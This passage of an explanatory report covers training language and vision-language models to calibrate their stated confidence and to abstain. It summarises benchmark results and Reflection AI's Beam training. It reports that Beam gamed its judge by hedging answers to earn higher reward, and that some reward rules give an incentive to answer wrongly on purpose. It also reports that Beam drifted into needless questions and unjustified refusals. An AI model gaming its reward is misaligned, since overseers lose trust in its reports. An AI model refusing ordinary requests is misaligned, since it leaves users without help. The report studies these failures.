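| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40% | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 39% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
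| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

SimpleQA is the most relevant test for confident factual errors, because the model has to recall obscure facts without documents. The combined reward removed more than half of the calibration error there, but the remaining ECE of 0.34 is still far too high for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with the combined reward got 91% right, so most of its ECE of 0.30 must come from underconfidence. The model trained for correctness looks better calibrated there only because it states 85 to 100% confidence for everything, which happens to suit easy questions.

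One likely explanation is that the model learned a general level of confidence from its training questions, of which it could answer fewer than half. That level is too high for SimpleQA and too low for CommonsenseQA. But the model had also learned, to some extent, to be more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. Its AUROC was above 0.5 on all six unfamiliar tests, from 0.55 on GPQA to 0.74 on GSM8K.

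One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, while the model trained with the combined reward answered David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence and noted that he was not well known in oceanography. Both answers are wrong, but the doubt expressed in the second gives a reader good reason to check it.

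The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. The benefit varied between models. The same training reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

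In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 73% in both cases. The researchers also showed the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis by DeepSeek-R1 before the reinforcement learning. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tests fell from 51% to 44%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an apparently random number as its final answer, even when the question was not about mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 50%.

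In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the logarithmic rule but remove its incentive to give wrong answers. The model answers first, and training then rewards only the confidence it states in that fixed answer. They train Llama 3 8B to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Test | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
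|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% → 63% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 26% → 25% | 0.53 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| MedQA (medical exams, unfamiliar) | 51% → 52% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (unfamiliar) | 69% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

For QAMPARI, the researchers trained a separate model to state a confidence for each of its answers. This test is the closest to what the doctor needs, because her answer also contains several claims with different chances of being right. Both calibration and discrimination were weaker on QAMPARI than on single trivia questions.

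A probe on the model's activations was as well calibrated as the trained model on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.02. On unfamiliar questions it did worse, at 0.21 on MedQA and 0.48 on CommonsenseQA. Training the model itself therefore seems to transfer better, though it doesn't solve the problem. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and both teams used short text questions, so their results don't show how well the training would work on a frontier model's long answers or its citations.

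### Small penalties at the top of the scale

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) after training and still be unreliable in its most confident claims. The squared penalty depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities, so a four-point error receives the same penalty anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic penalty for the same error is larger near 0% and 100%. The table gives the expected loss per claim from overconfidence.

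| True probability | Stated confidence | Loss, squared rule | Loss, logarithmic rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

If a model makes 100 claims that each have a 95% chance of being right, stating 99% confidence instead of 95% gains a total of 0.23 points on the 95 right claims under the squared rule and loses 0.39 on the five wrong ones. The net loss is 0.16 points out of about 90. The model has to learn from this small difference during training, while much larger rewards depend on whether its answers are right.

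The logarithmic rule penalises the same mistake about 26 times as heavily, although the two scales are not directly comparable. It is better suited to high-confidence claims, but the way developers apply it can remove some of the benefit. Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat a stated 10 as 99.9%, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A model then maximises its expected reward by stating 10 when the true chance is above about 98%, and 9 when it is between about 85% and 98%. Even a perfectly trained model would give a 9 both to a claim with an 86% chance of being right and to one with a 97% chance, so the scale is too coarse for a hospital that needs a 95% threshold.

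A developer could design a rule that penalizes overconfidence more heavily where it matters most. The proof by Damani and colleagues uses the fact that every proper scoring rule has a weight w(t) for each confidence level t. The loss from stating q when the true probability is a lower value p is

loss = ∫ w(t) × (t − p) dt, from t = p to t = q

For the squared rule, w(t) is always 2. For the logarithmic rule it is 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. Suppose a developer sets the weight to 200 between 90% and 99% and keeps it at 2 elsewhere. A model that is right 95% of the time would then lose an average of 0.16 points per claim by stating 99%, a hundred times as much as before. To ensure that the model still scored best by giving its most likely answer, the developer would have to award about 2 points for a right answer instead of 1. Neither team tested a rule like this.

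A better rule would still need accurate labels. If 2% of the answer key used in training is wrong, a model that is always right will appear to be right 98% of the time. Training would then teach it to state 98%, and it could not learn to distinguish claims that warrant 98% confidence from those that warrant 99.9%. At high confidence, errors in the answer key can be as common as the model's own errors.

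### How Reflection AI trained Beam to abstain

A developer can also reward a model for abstaining, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the experiments above. The company calls the method knowledge calibration and used it in about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

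The questions came from web documents in Beam's own pretraining data. Each had one short answer, which Beam had to give from memory. One asks in what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his studio in Greenwich Village (1948). Another asks which section of the California Fish and Game Code covers notification of certain changes to streambeds (Section 1602). Filters removed questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date, rested on a false premise or had no answer in the source document. A web search then verified the answers.

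Beam rarely abstained at first, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. In Reflection AI's equation for this training, a behaviour spreads at a speed proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the share of responses that show it. This factor is 0.01 for a behaviour in 1% of responses and 0.21 for one in 30%. By this equation, a rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it earns a high reward.

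The company therefore began with supervised examples, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. It took them from an earlier version of Beam, because examples from another model would reflect what that model knew. For each question, it sampled 16 responses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering. The abstentions came from questions where the model mostly abstained and never answered correctly. The correct answers came from questions where it mostly answered correctly and never answered incorrectly.

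Next, the company selected questions that Beam could learn from. A right answer earned a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for all the responses to the same question. If Beam gave ten wrong answers and abstained six times, the average would be 0.19, so training would encourage abstaining. With ten right answers and six abstentions, the average would be 0.81, so training would encourage answering. If all 16 responses earned the same reward, Beam would learn nothing from the question. Reflection AI discarded such questions, divided the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the bands with low rewards, it kept only questions on which Beam had abstained at least once.

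A separate model judged the answers. If Beam's probability of being right is p, answering earns an expected reward of p and abstaining earns 0.5, so Beam should answer when p is above 0.5. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, which balances right and wrong answers in the same way as AA-Omniscience's net score.

Beam made fewer confident errors as training progressed. Its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly stable, which suggests that it had learned when to abstain. But the chart for this result covers only 117 held-out questions, so a loss of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

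Reflection AI also tested whether Beam still abstained when it reasoned for longer. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Afterwards, it did so for only 12%. The first figure shows how longer reasoning can lead a model to a specific answer that it doesn't know to be right. The fall is encouraging, but the two percentages probably describe different sets of questions, because training also changed which questions Beam abstained on at low effort. They also leave out how many abstentions became right answers, which is needed to judge whether the extra reasoning was worthwhile.

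### How Beam exploited hedged answers

The company first tried a reward with five levels, citing Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). From highest to lowest, the levels were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In principle, five levels can teach a model more than three can, because they distinguish "1948" from "probably 1948".

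But the judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection AI does not give the reward values or the phrases involved, but an invented example shows how such an incentive can arise. Suppose the five rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. With a fair judge, a hedged answer has an expected reward of

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

This is the best choice when p is between 40% and 60%, which is reasonable. Now suppose the model writes "1948, I believe", and the judge treats this as confident when the answer is right and as hedged when it is wrong. The expected reward becomes

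p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p

Adding "I believe" to an answer brings a higher reward than answering plainly whenever the answer's chance of being right is below 100%, and a higher reward than abstaining whenever that chance is above 29%. The model would learn to add "I believe" to nearly everything, including claims with a 30% chance of being right, so readers would learn almost nothing from the phrase.

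Reflection AI went back to three levels and told the judge to penalize answers that were empty or offered several alternatives. A hedged answer now counts as an abstention and earns 0.5 whether it is right or wrong. The company chose this partly to avoid teaching Beam to refuse in other situations, where a tentative answer may be more useful than none.

This removes the bonus for vague wording, but a wrong hedged answer now scores no lower than "I don't know". Beam could write "probably 1947" about a studio that opened in 1948 and still earn 0.5. A reader who overlooks "probably" would believe a false date. A number such as 70% is harder to exploit, because software can apply a scoring rule to it without interpreting the wording.

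### What training for abstention leaves unsolved

Reflection AI states that knowledge calibration affects whether the model answers a question but does not change what it knows. The training reduces wrong answers without adding right ones. If Beam does not know a drug's recommended dose, the best it can do is abstain, and the doctor still has to look the dose up.

A threshold of 50% is also far too low for dangerous errors. A model that follows it perfectly would state a dose that has only a 51% chance of being right. To set a different threshold t, the developer can keep the rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and give t for abstaining. If a dose calls for a 99% threshold, abstaining should earn 0.99. But such a high threshold is hard to learn because the model must distinguish claims that are right 97% of the time from those that are right 99% of the time.

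Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give 0 for an abstention and vary the penalty for errors instead, as in the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. In experiments on logic puzzles, different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. The researchers also found that frontier models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions when only the prompt warned of severe penalties. Similarly, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 in I-CALM hardly changed the share of wrong answers.

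A threshold fixed during training may not suit every user. Someone preparing for a quiz may want an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and a hospital may need 99%. If the model states its confidence, each can apply a different threshold to it. Training for abstention alone does not provide that confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the same rewards as Beam's, then told it always to answer and to state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained with the combined reward. It had been trained only to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. A developer could instead vary the threshold during training and include it in each prompt, but users would still have to state a threshold.

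Too much abstention makes a model useless, but a reward can still favor it. A model that declines every question makes no confident errors and earns 0.5 per question under Beam's reward, while one that answers everything and is right 40% of the time averages 0.4. Reflection AI therefore reports accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, leaving no right answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

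Training a model to abstain or hedge on one task can also make it do so on others. Reflection AI saw a related problem when it trained Beam to ask questions if a simulated customer had left out necessary information. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company had to add penalties for needless questions, unjustified refusals, and asking for clarification instead of answering. A developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" about obscure dates should therefore also check that it still answers when the date is in a document the user supplied.

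## Why does confidence fail when the claim depends on an image?

A claim about an image can be wrong because the model misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but reasoned badly. A single confidence figure covers both steps, so a reader can't tell which to check. Models can also answer based on what an image is likely to show. When asked about images that nobody had supplied, leading models from 2025 described them more than 60% of the time, without any warning. Their citations to visual sources can be just as misleading. Only three of the 20 models in one benchmark gave both the right answer and the right location for more than half the questions.

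### A misread digit

Suppose the doctor's scan includes a table of laboratory results on page 3. The fourth row gives the patient's kidney function as 38, but the first digit is smudged. The guideline calls for a lower dose when kidney function is below 50. The model replies that kidney function is 88, according to the fourth row of the table on page 3, so the patient does not need a lower dose.

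The model cited the right row and applied the guideline correctly to the number 88. Its only mistake was misreading 38 as 88, which made the advice wrong. If it had read 38 correctly but applied another drug's threshold of 30, it would have given the same advice, but the error would have been in its reasoning.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) makes a similar distinction between perception, which means correctly identifying what a diagram shows, and reasoning, which means deriving an answer from it. A model that misidentifies an element can then reason from that false premise to a wrong value.

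If a model has a 70% chance of reading a number on a scan correctly and a 99% chance of applying the guideline correctly, both steps are right about 69% of the time (0.70 × 0.99). Swapping the two figures gives the same result, even though a doctor checking the answer should look at the scan in the first case and the guideline in the second.

Confidence can also rise after a misreading. Suppose the model gives 88 a probability of 60% and 38 a probability of 40%. It would advise the full dose 99% of the time after reading 88 and 2% of the time after reading 38. Before it commits to a number, the probability of that advice is

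0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.60

Once the model has written "88", the later tokens depend on that number, and the probability of the same advice rises to 99%. An evaluator who looked only at the conclusion's token probabilities would see no sign of the smudge.

### Misreading is common, but the share depends on the task

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the main cause of 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks that test intuitive visual reasoning. For still images, 66% of failures came from misperception, such as misreading an object's orientation or misidentifying it. In videos, the models more often missed the decisive cue. Reasoning from correct facts to a wrong conclusion caused at most 6% of all failures, although tasks built around seeing should produce few reasoning errors.

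When five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. A second model may therefore be a weaker check on claims about an image than the earlier results on text suggest, though two models can fail for the same reason and still give different answers.

Errors on visual mathematics problems are split more evenly between misperception and other causes. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista, a set of such problems, to misperception. The reasoning steps after the misreading often looked consistent.

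*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests whether a model can read a diagram, whether it can solve the same problem from text, and whether it can do both together. Models sometimes pass the two separate tests but fail the combined one, so high confidence in each step would not guarantee a right answer. Reinforcement learning reduced errors of perception and reasoning, but failures to combine the two made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

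### When expectations outweigh the image

A model learns from text which values are common. Ideally, it would combine that expectation with the evidence in the image:

odds of 88 over 38 = odds from expectation × odds from the image

Suppose 88 is nine times as common as 38 in the training text, and the smudged first digit looks three times as much like a 3 as like an 8. If these are the only two possibilities, multiplying the odds gives 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1 in favor of 88, or a probability of 75%. If the page is blank, the image provides no evidence against 88, and its probability rises to 90%. Real models need not combine evidence this way, but the example shows how a model could become more confident in the expected value as the image provides less information.

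A model can be calibrated even if it ignores the image. If 90 of 100 patients have normal kidney function, a model that ignores every scan and reports normal function with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But it is wrong about all ten patients who need a lower dose.

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations by editing an image so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 32% of questions about edited medical images correctly and gave the usual answer to 66%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 42% and 57%. GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 85% of counting questions, but to only 15% of questions about industrial images. The models generally did well on the unedited images, so the questions were answerable.

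*CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pictures of familiar subjects altered to show an unusual number of some feature. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. People made few errors. The models did better when a prompt warned them that counts might be unusual, when they could reason first, or when the researchers directed their attention to the relevant part of the image. So the models had extracted some of the evidence but given it too little weight. The pictures were synthetic, so the drop may be larger or smaller for real scans.

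Models sometimes follow the image instead of their expectations. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), every model named the color of the object shown with over 80% accuracy, even when the color was unusual. The models made more errors when they were shown the same picture and asked what color most such objects are, because they often gave the color in the picture. Similarly, a doctor who asked for the usual dose of a drug could be given an unusual dose that the model had read from the page in the image, though the study did not test this.

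### Answers about images that nobody supplied

The clearest test of whether an answer depends on an image is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. They counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing uncertainty or noting that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

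The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, including a brain scan, an electrocardiogram and a photograph of skin, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but more responses named a disease, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent diagnosis for a healthy patient.

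A model can score well on an image benchmark without using the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and medical benchmarks were among the most affected. Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions and could not have diagnosed a patient from an X-ray.

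To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This check can miss many of them. GPT-5.1 got fewer questions right when told to guess than when asked as if the image were there.

Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This drop makes the model seem to use images less than it does. The procedure removes every question GPT-5.1 got right from text, including lucky guesses, so the model would score 0 on the rest if it repeated its text-only answers.

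A model could also realistically be given the wrong image, such as when a hospital system sends one patient's X-ray with another patient's question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about radiographs, pathology slides, documents and other images. They asked each question with the right image, a black image, a different image of the same kind and an image of another kind.

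When the image was not valid, the models answered as if it were in 45 to 88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of them, did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the same kind and 24% of images of another kind. Its overall rate was 45%, compared with 39% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 28% for the 72-billion-parameter version. These rates are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's flags in a sample.

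Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference in their average training loss is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty as in semantic entropy. In the example of 100 patients, the image settles the answer, so the second term is 0 and ignoring it costs 0.33 nats per question. If normal and poor kidney function were equally common, ignoring the image would cost 0.69 nats. The more predictable the answer, the less the model gains in training by looking at the image. Training data also rarely include missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline them.

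When the researchers added such images to the training data and marked declining as the correct response, the mirage rate fell to between 3 and 18%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate, averaged over four training runs, fell to 0.4% for black images but remained at 24% for wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made the model decline 4 to 25% of valid images, depending on the run.

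### How well models state their confidence about images

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to state a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. They compared models tuned to follow instructions, models that reason in text, and models that also use the image while they reason. The tasks covered image understanding, video, factual questions about images, and visual mathematics.

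The researchers tested the models in three scenarios. In the ordinary scenario, the question was typed and the image attached. In another, the whole question was inside the image. In the last, the models received the same content either as an image or as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as an equation. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | How it reasons | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects): accuracy, ECE | MathVista: accuracy, ECE | Same content: ECE with image, with text |
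|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 73.7%, 0.047 | 50.0%, 0.242 | 0.037, 0.081 |
| o4-mini | With images | 68.7%, 0.174 | 48.5%, 0.388 | 0.110, 0.058 |
| o1 | In text | 70.4%, 0.245 | 46.7%, 0.474 | 0.265, 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0%, 0.321 | 47.9%, 0.485 | 0.216, 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.9%, 0.466 | 0.431, 0.200 |

Most models without image-based reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on most tasks, and their calibration curves in mathematics showed clear overconfidence. The two models that reason with images were better calibrated on every task in the ordinary scenario. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this, because o3 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B had almost the same accuracy on MathVista, but o3's ECE was about half as large.

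For most models, calibration was worse when the same content came as an image. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 when they were given as equations and 0.353 when they were given as graphs. Its confidence did not fall enough to reflect its errors on the graphs. Putting the question inside the image also made calibration worse, even for o3 and o4-mini.

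Xuan and colleagues also asked a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in that description before answering. This reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.43 to 0.37. The improvement is small, but the method gives the doctor a separate confidence rating for the model's description of the image. Researchers have since tried to improve this rating through training.

The advantage of reasoning with images is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Both models with this ability come from OpenAI, which has not published enough about their training to rule out other causes. The published results also include only ECE, which does not measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

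### Stated and internal confidence on the same answers

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two signals on photographs of food. Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters, had to pick the correct dish from four names. Ferdous altered 100 photographs in six ways, including blur, compression and low light, each at three levels of severity. With the originals, this gave 1,900 answers per model. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

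Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90% in all conditions. On the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, roughly the level of guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. Its internal confidence fell by only six percentage points.

In most other conditions, internal confidence identified errors much better than stated confidence did. On the original photographs, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence, but accuracy was 99%, so that result rests on a single wrong answer. The evidence is stronger for severe blur (0.96 against 0.57) and severe loss of resolution (0.95 against 0.50), which produced seven or eight errors each. In the darkest photographs, neither signal identified errors well (0.62 and 0.68). SmolVLM's internal confidence was less reliable, and the model rarely stated a confidence.

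Ferdous fitted temperature scaling, a recalibration method, on clear photographs. This reduced expected calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in the darkest ones. He therefore recommends a separate check of image quality before the photograph is given to the model.

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared the probability a model gave its chosen option's token with the confidence it stated in that option. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

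| Model and benchmark | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench (general images) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar (questions that need the image) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

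On MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, token confidence had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all seven models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a lower ECE with stated confidence on all three benchmarks. For GPT-4o, token confidence is still the better guide to which answers to check, because its AUROC is higher.

The ranking reversed on MMMU-Pro for at least four of the five open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, so wrong answers tended to get higher probabilities than right ones. This exception needs confirmation because the published figures imply that this small model answered about 54% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o only 37%, which suggests a problem with the test.

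Dang and colleagues also combined the two signals with a formula fitted to labelled answers. For GPT-4o on MMStar, this reduced ECE to 0.08, but AUROC fell slightly below that of token confidence alone.

In both studies, token probabilities usually identified errors better than stated confidence, but either signal could fail on difficult inputs. Neither study shows that larger models state their confidence equally badly. Ferdous tested two very small models on one set of photographs, and the newest models in the main comparison by Dang and colleagues either have at most 8 billion parameters or date from 2024. The good calibration of o3 suggests that stated confidence can improve a great deal. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't give an unexpected misreading of a number as its answer. The failure in low light is the result most worth testing on a current model,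 because a hospital could repeat the test cheaply with darkened scans.

### Citing a page, a table or a region

A model can cite visual evidence by naming a page or table, or by drawing a box around the relevant part. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the box contains the evidence, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. To find the crucial evidence, software hid each element in turn and checked whether a strong model could still answer. A response passed the strictest test only if both the answer and the cited region were right. The table gives scores out of 100.

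| Model | Answer quality | Answer and region both right | Crucial evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 | 11.3 |

Three of these models answered almost equally well, but their joint scores for answer and region ranged from 17.5 to 76. A good answer is therefore weak evidence that the citation is right. The joint score is also fairly lenient. GPT-5.4 scored 59 although it cited less than a third of the crucial evidence, so a response could pass without citing all of it.

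Newer models do much better on the joint test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47, 29 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although its answers were only slightly worse. Comparing these results with earlier benchmarks is harder. Ma and colleagues describe two from 2025: VISA, which examined citation quality in only 50 cases, and FinRAGBench-V, which had no reference boxes for its questions and used another model to judge the citations.

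De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, tested 16 models and found weak results even when a model had to search only one page. The grounding score, which measures whether a model located the right element, rarely exceeded 35% for models with more than 30 billion parameters and was often below 10% for those with up to 3 billion. Software also chose the reference regions here, by finding the element whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in the answer. Human reviewers found these choices more than 95% accurate for some of the source datasets, so some apparent errors may come from incorrect labels.

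Training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these examples raised their scores by more than 20 points, above those of larger models not trained on them. Part of the problem may therefore be drawing the box, since a model could use the right paragraph and still give the wrong coordinates.

*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) has the model quote its evidence instead of giving coordinates, and software then finds the quote on the page. This could also help with the misread kidney result. A box around the fourth row would be correct even though the model read 88, and the doctor would have to look at the row to notice the error. If the model had to quote "88" and separate text-recognition software read 38, the search would fail and could trigger a warning. Quoting would not help if both systems misread the smudge in the same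 way, or if the evidence were a shadow on an X-ray with no text to quote.

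## Can confidence be trained to reflect what the model saw?

Training can bring a vision-language model's confidence much closer to its accuracy on questions about images, and can lower it when the image is missing. One method, VL-Calibration, reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.40 to 0.07. But when researchers inserted an error into the description, reasoning or answer that this model was rating, its confidence fell by only 6.5 percentage points on average. Its confidence can therefore match its accuracy on average without showing whether it read a particular image correctly. On medical images, the methods tested so far have left an average ECE of roughly 0.14 to 0.26.

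### Separate scores for the image and the reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to rate their reading of an image separately from their reasoning. The model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and then gives each step a score from 0 to 10. Software divides the scores by 10 and combines the visual score v and the reasoning score r with a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × v × r ÷ (v + r)

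Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in its reasoning but only 0.3 in the digit it read. The combined confidence is the harmonic mean, 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, while a plain average would give 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so high confidence in the reasoning does less to offset low confidence in the reading.

The combined score of 0.45 can't be the probability that both steps are right, because that probability can't exceed the lower of the two, which is 30% here if the step scores are accurate. Training compares only the combined score with whether the answer was right. So 0.45 may be accurate for the answer, but then 0.9 and 0.3 can't both be accurate for the steps unless the model often reaches the right answer after a mistake. The two scores can show a doctor which step is weaker, but she shouldn't take 0.3 as a 30% chance that the reading is right.

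### Rating a description without an answer key

The training data include the right answer to each question but not a correct description of each image. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate how far the model's description deserves confidence, using two measurements. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities change (the KL divergence). A large change means that the description depends on the image. They also measure the entropy of the token probabilities with the full image. Then

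visual certainty = ln(divergence) − ln(entropy)

In the earlier kidney example, suppose the model gives 88 a probability of 90% and 38 a probability of 10% when most of the scan is hidden.

| What the scan shows | Probabilities with the full scan | Divergence | Entropy | Visual certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 38 | 38: 99%, 88: 1% | 2.22 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| A clear 88 | 88: 99%, 38: 1% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
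| A smudged digit | 88: 60%, 38: 40% | 0.31 | 0.67 | −0.8 |

The smudged scan gets the lowest value, as it should. But a clear 88 gets a much lower value than a clear 38, only because the model expected 88. And if the scan clearly showed 33 and the model misread it as 38 with 99% probability, the value would be 3.7 again. The signal measures whether the description depends on the image and how certain the model is, not whether the description is right. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, the signal detected those judged wrong with an AUROC of 0.75.

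Software converts each value to a target between 0 and 1 for the visual score by comparing it with the others in its training batch. An average description therefore gets a target near 0.5 whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong, which is another reason not to treat the visual score as a probability.

With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = c − 2 × (combined confidence − c)² − 0.4 × (v − target)²

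The first two terms are the reward of Damani and colleagues with the penalty doubled, which removes its safeguard against deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the combined confidence is accurate, these terms average p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so, as with the logarithmic reward, the model could gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. It doesn't seem to have learned to do so, because its accuracy rose.

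### What VL-Calibration improved

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Original | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| | Best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |
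| Qwen3-VL 8B | Original | 61.0% | 0.55 | 0.401 |
| | Best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.171 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.76 | 0.071 |

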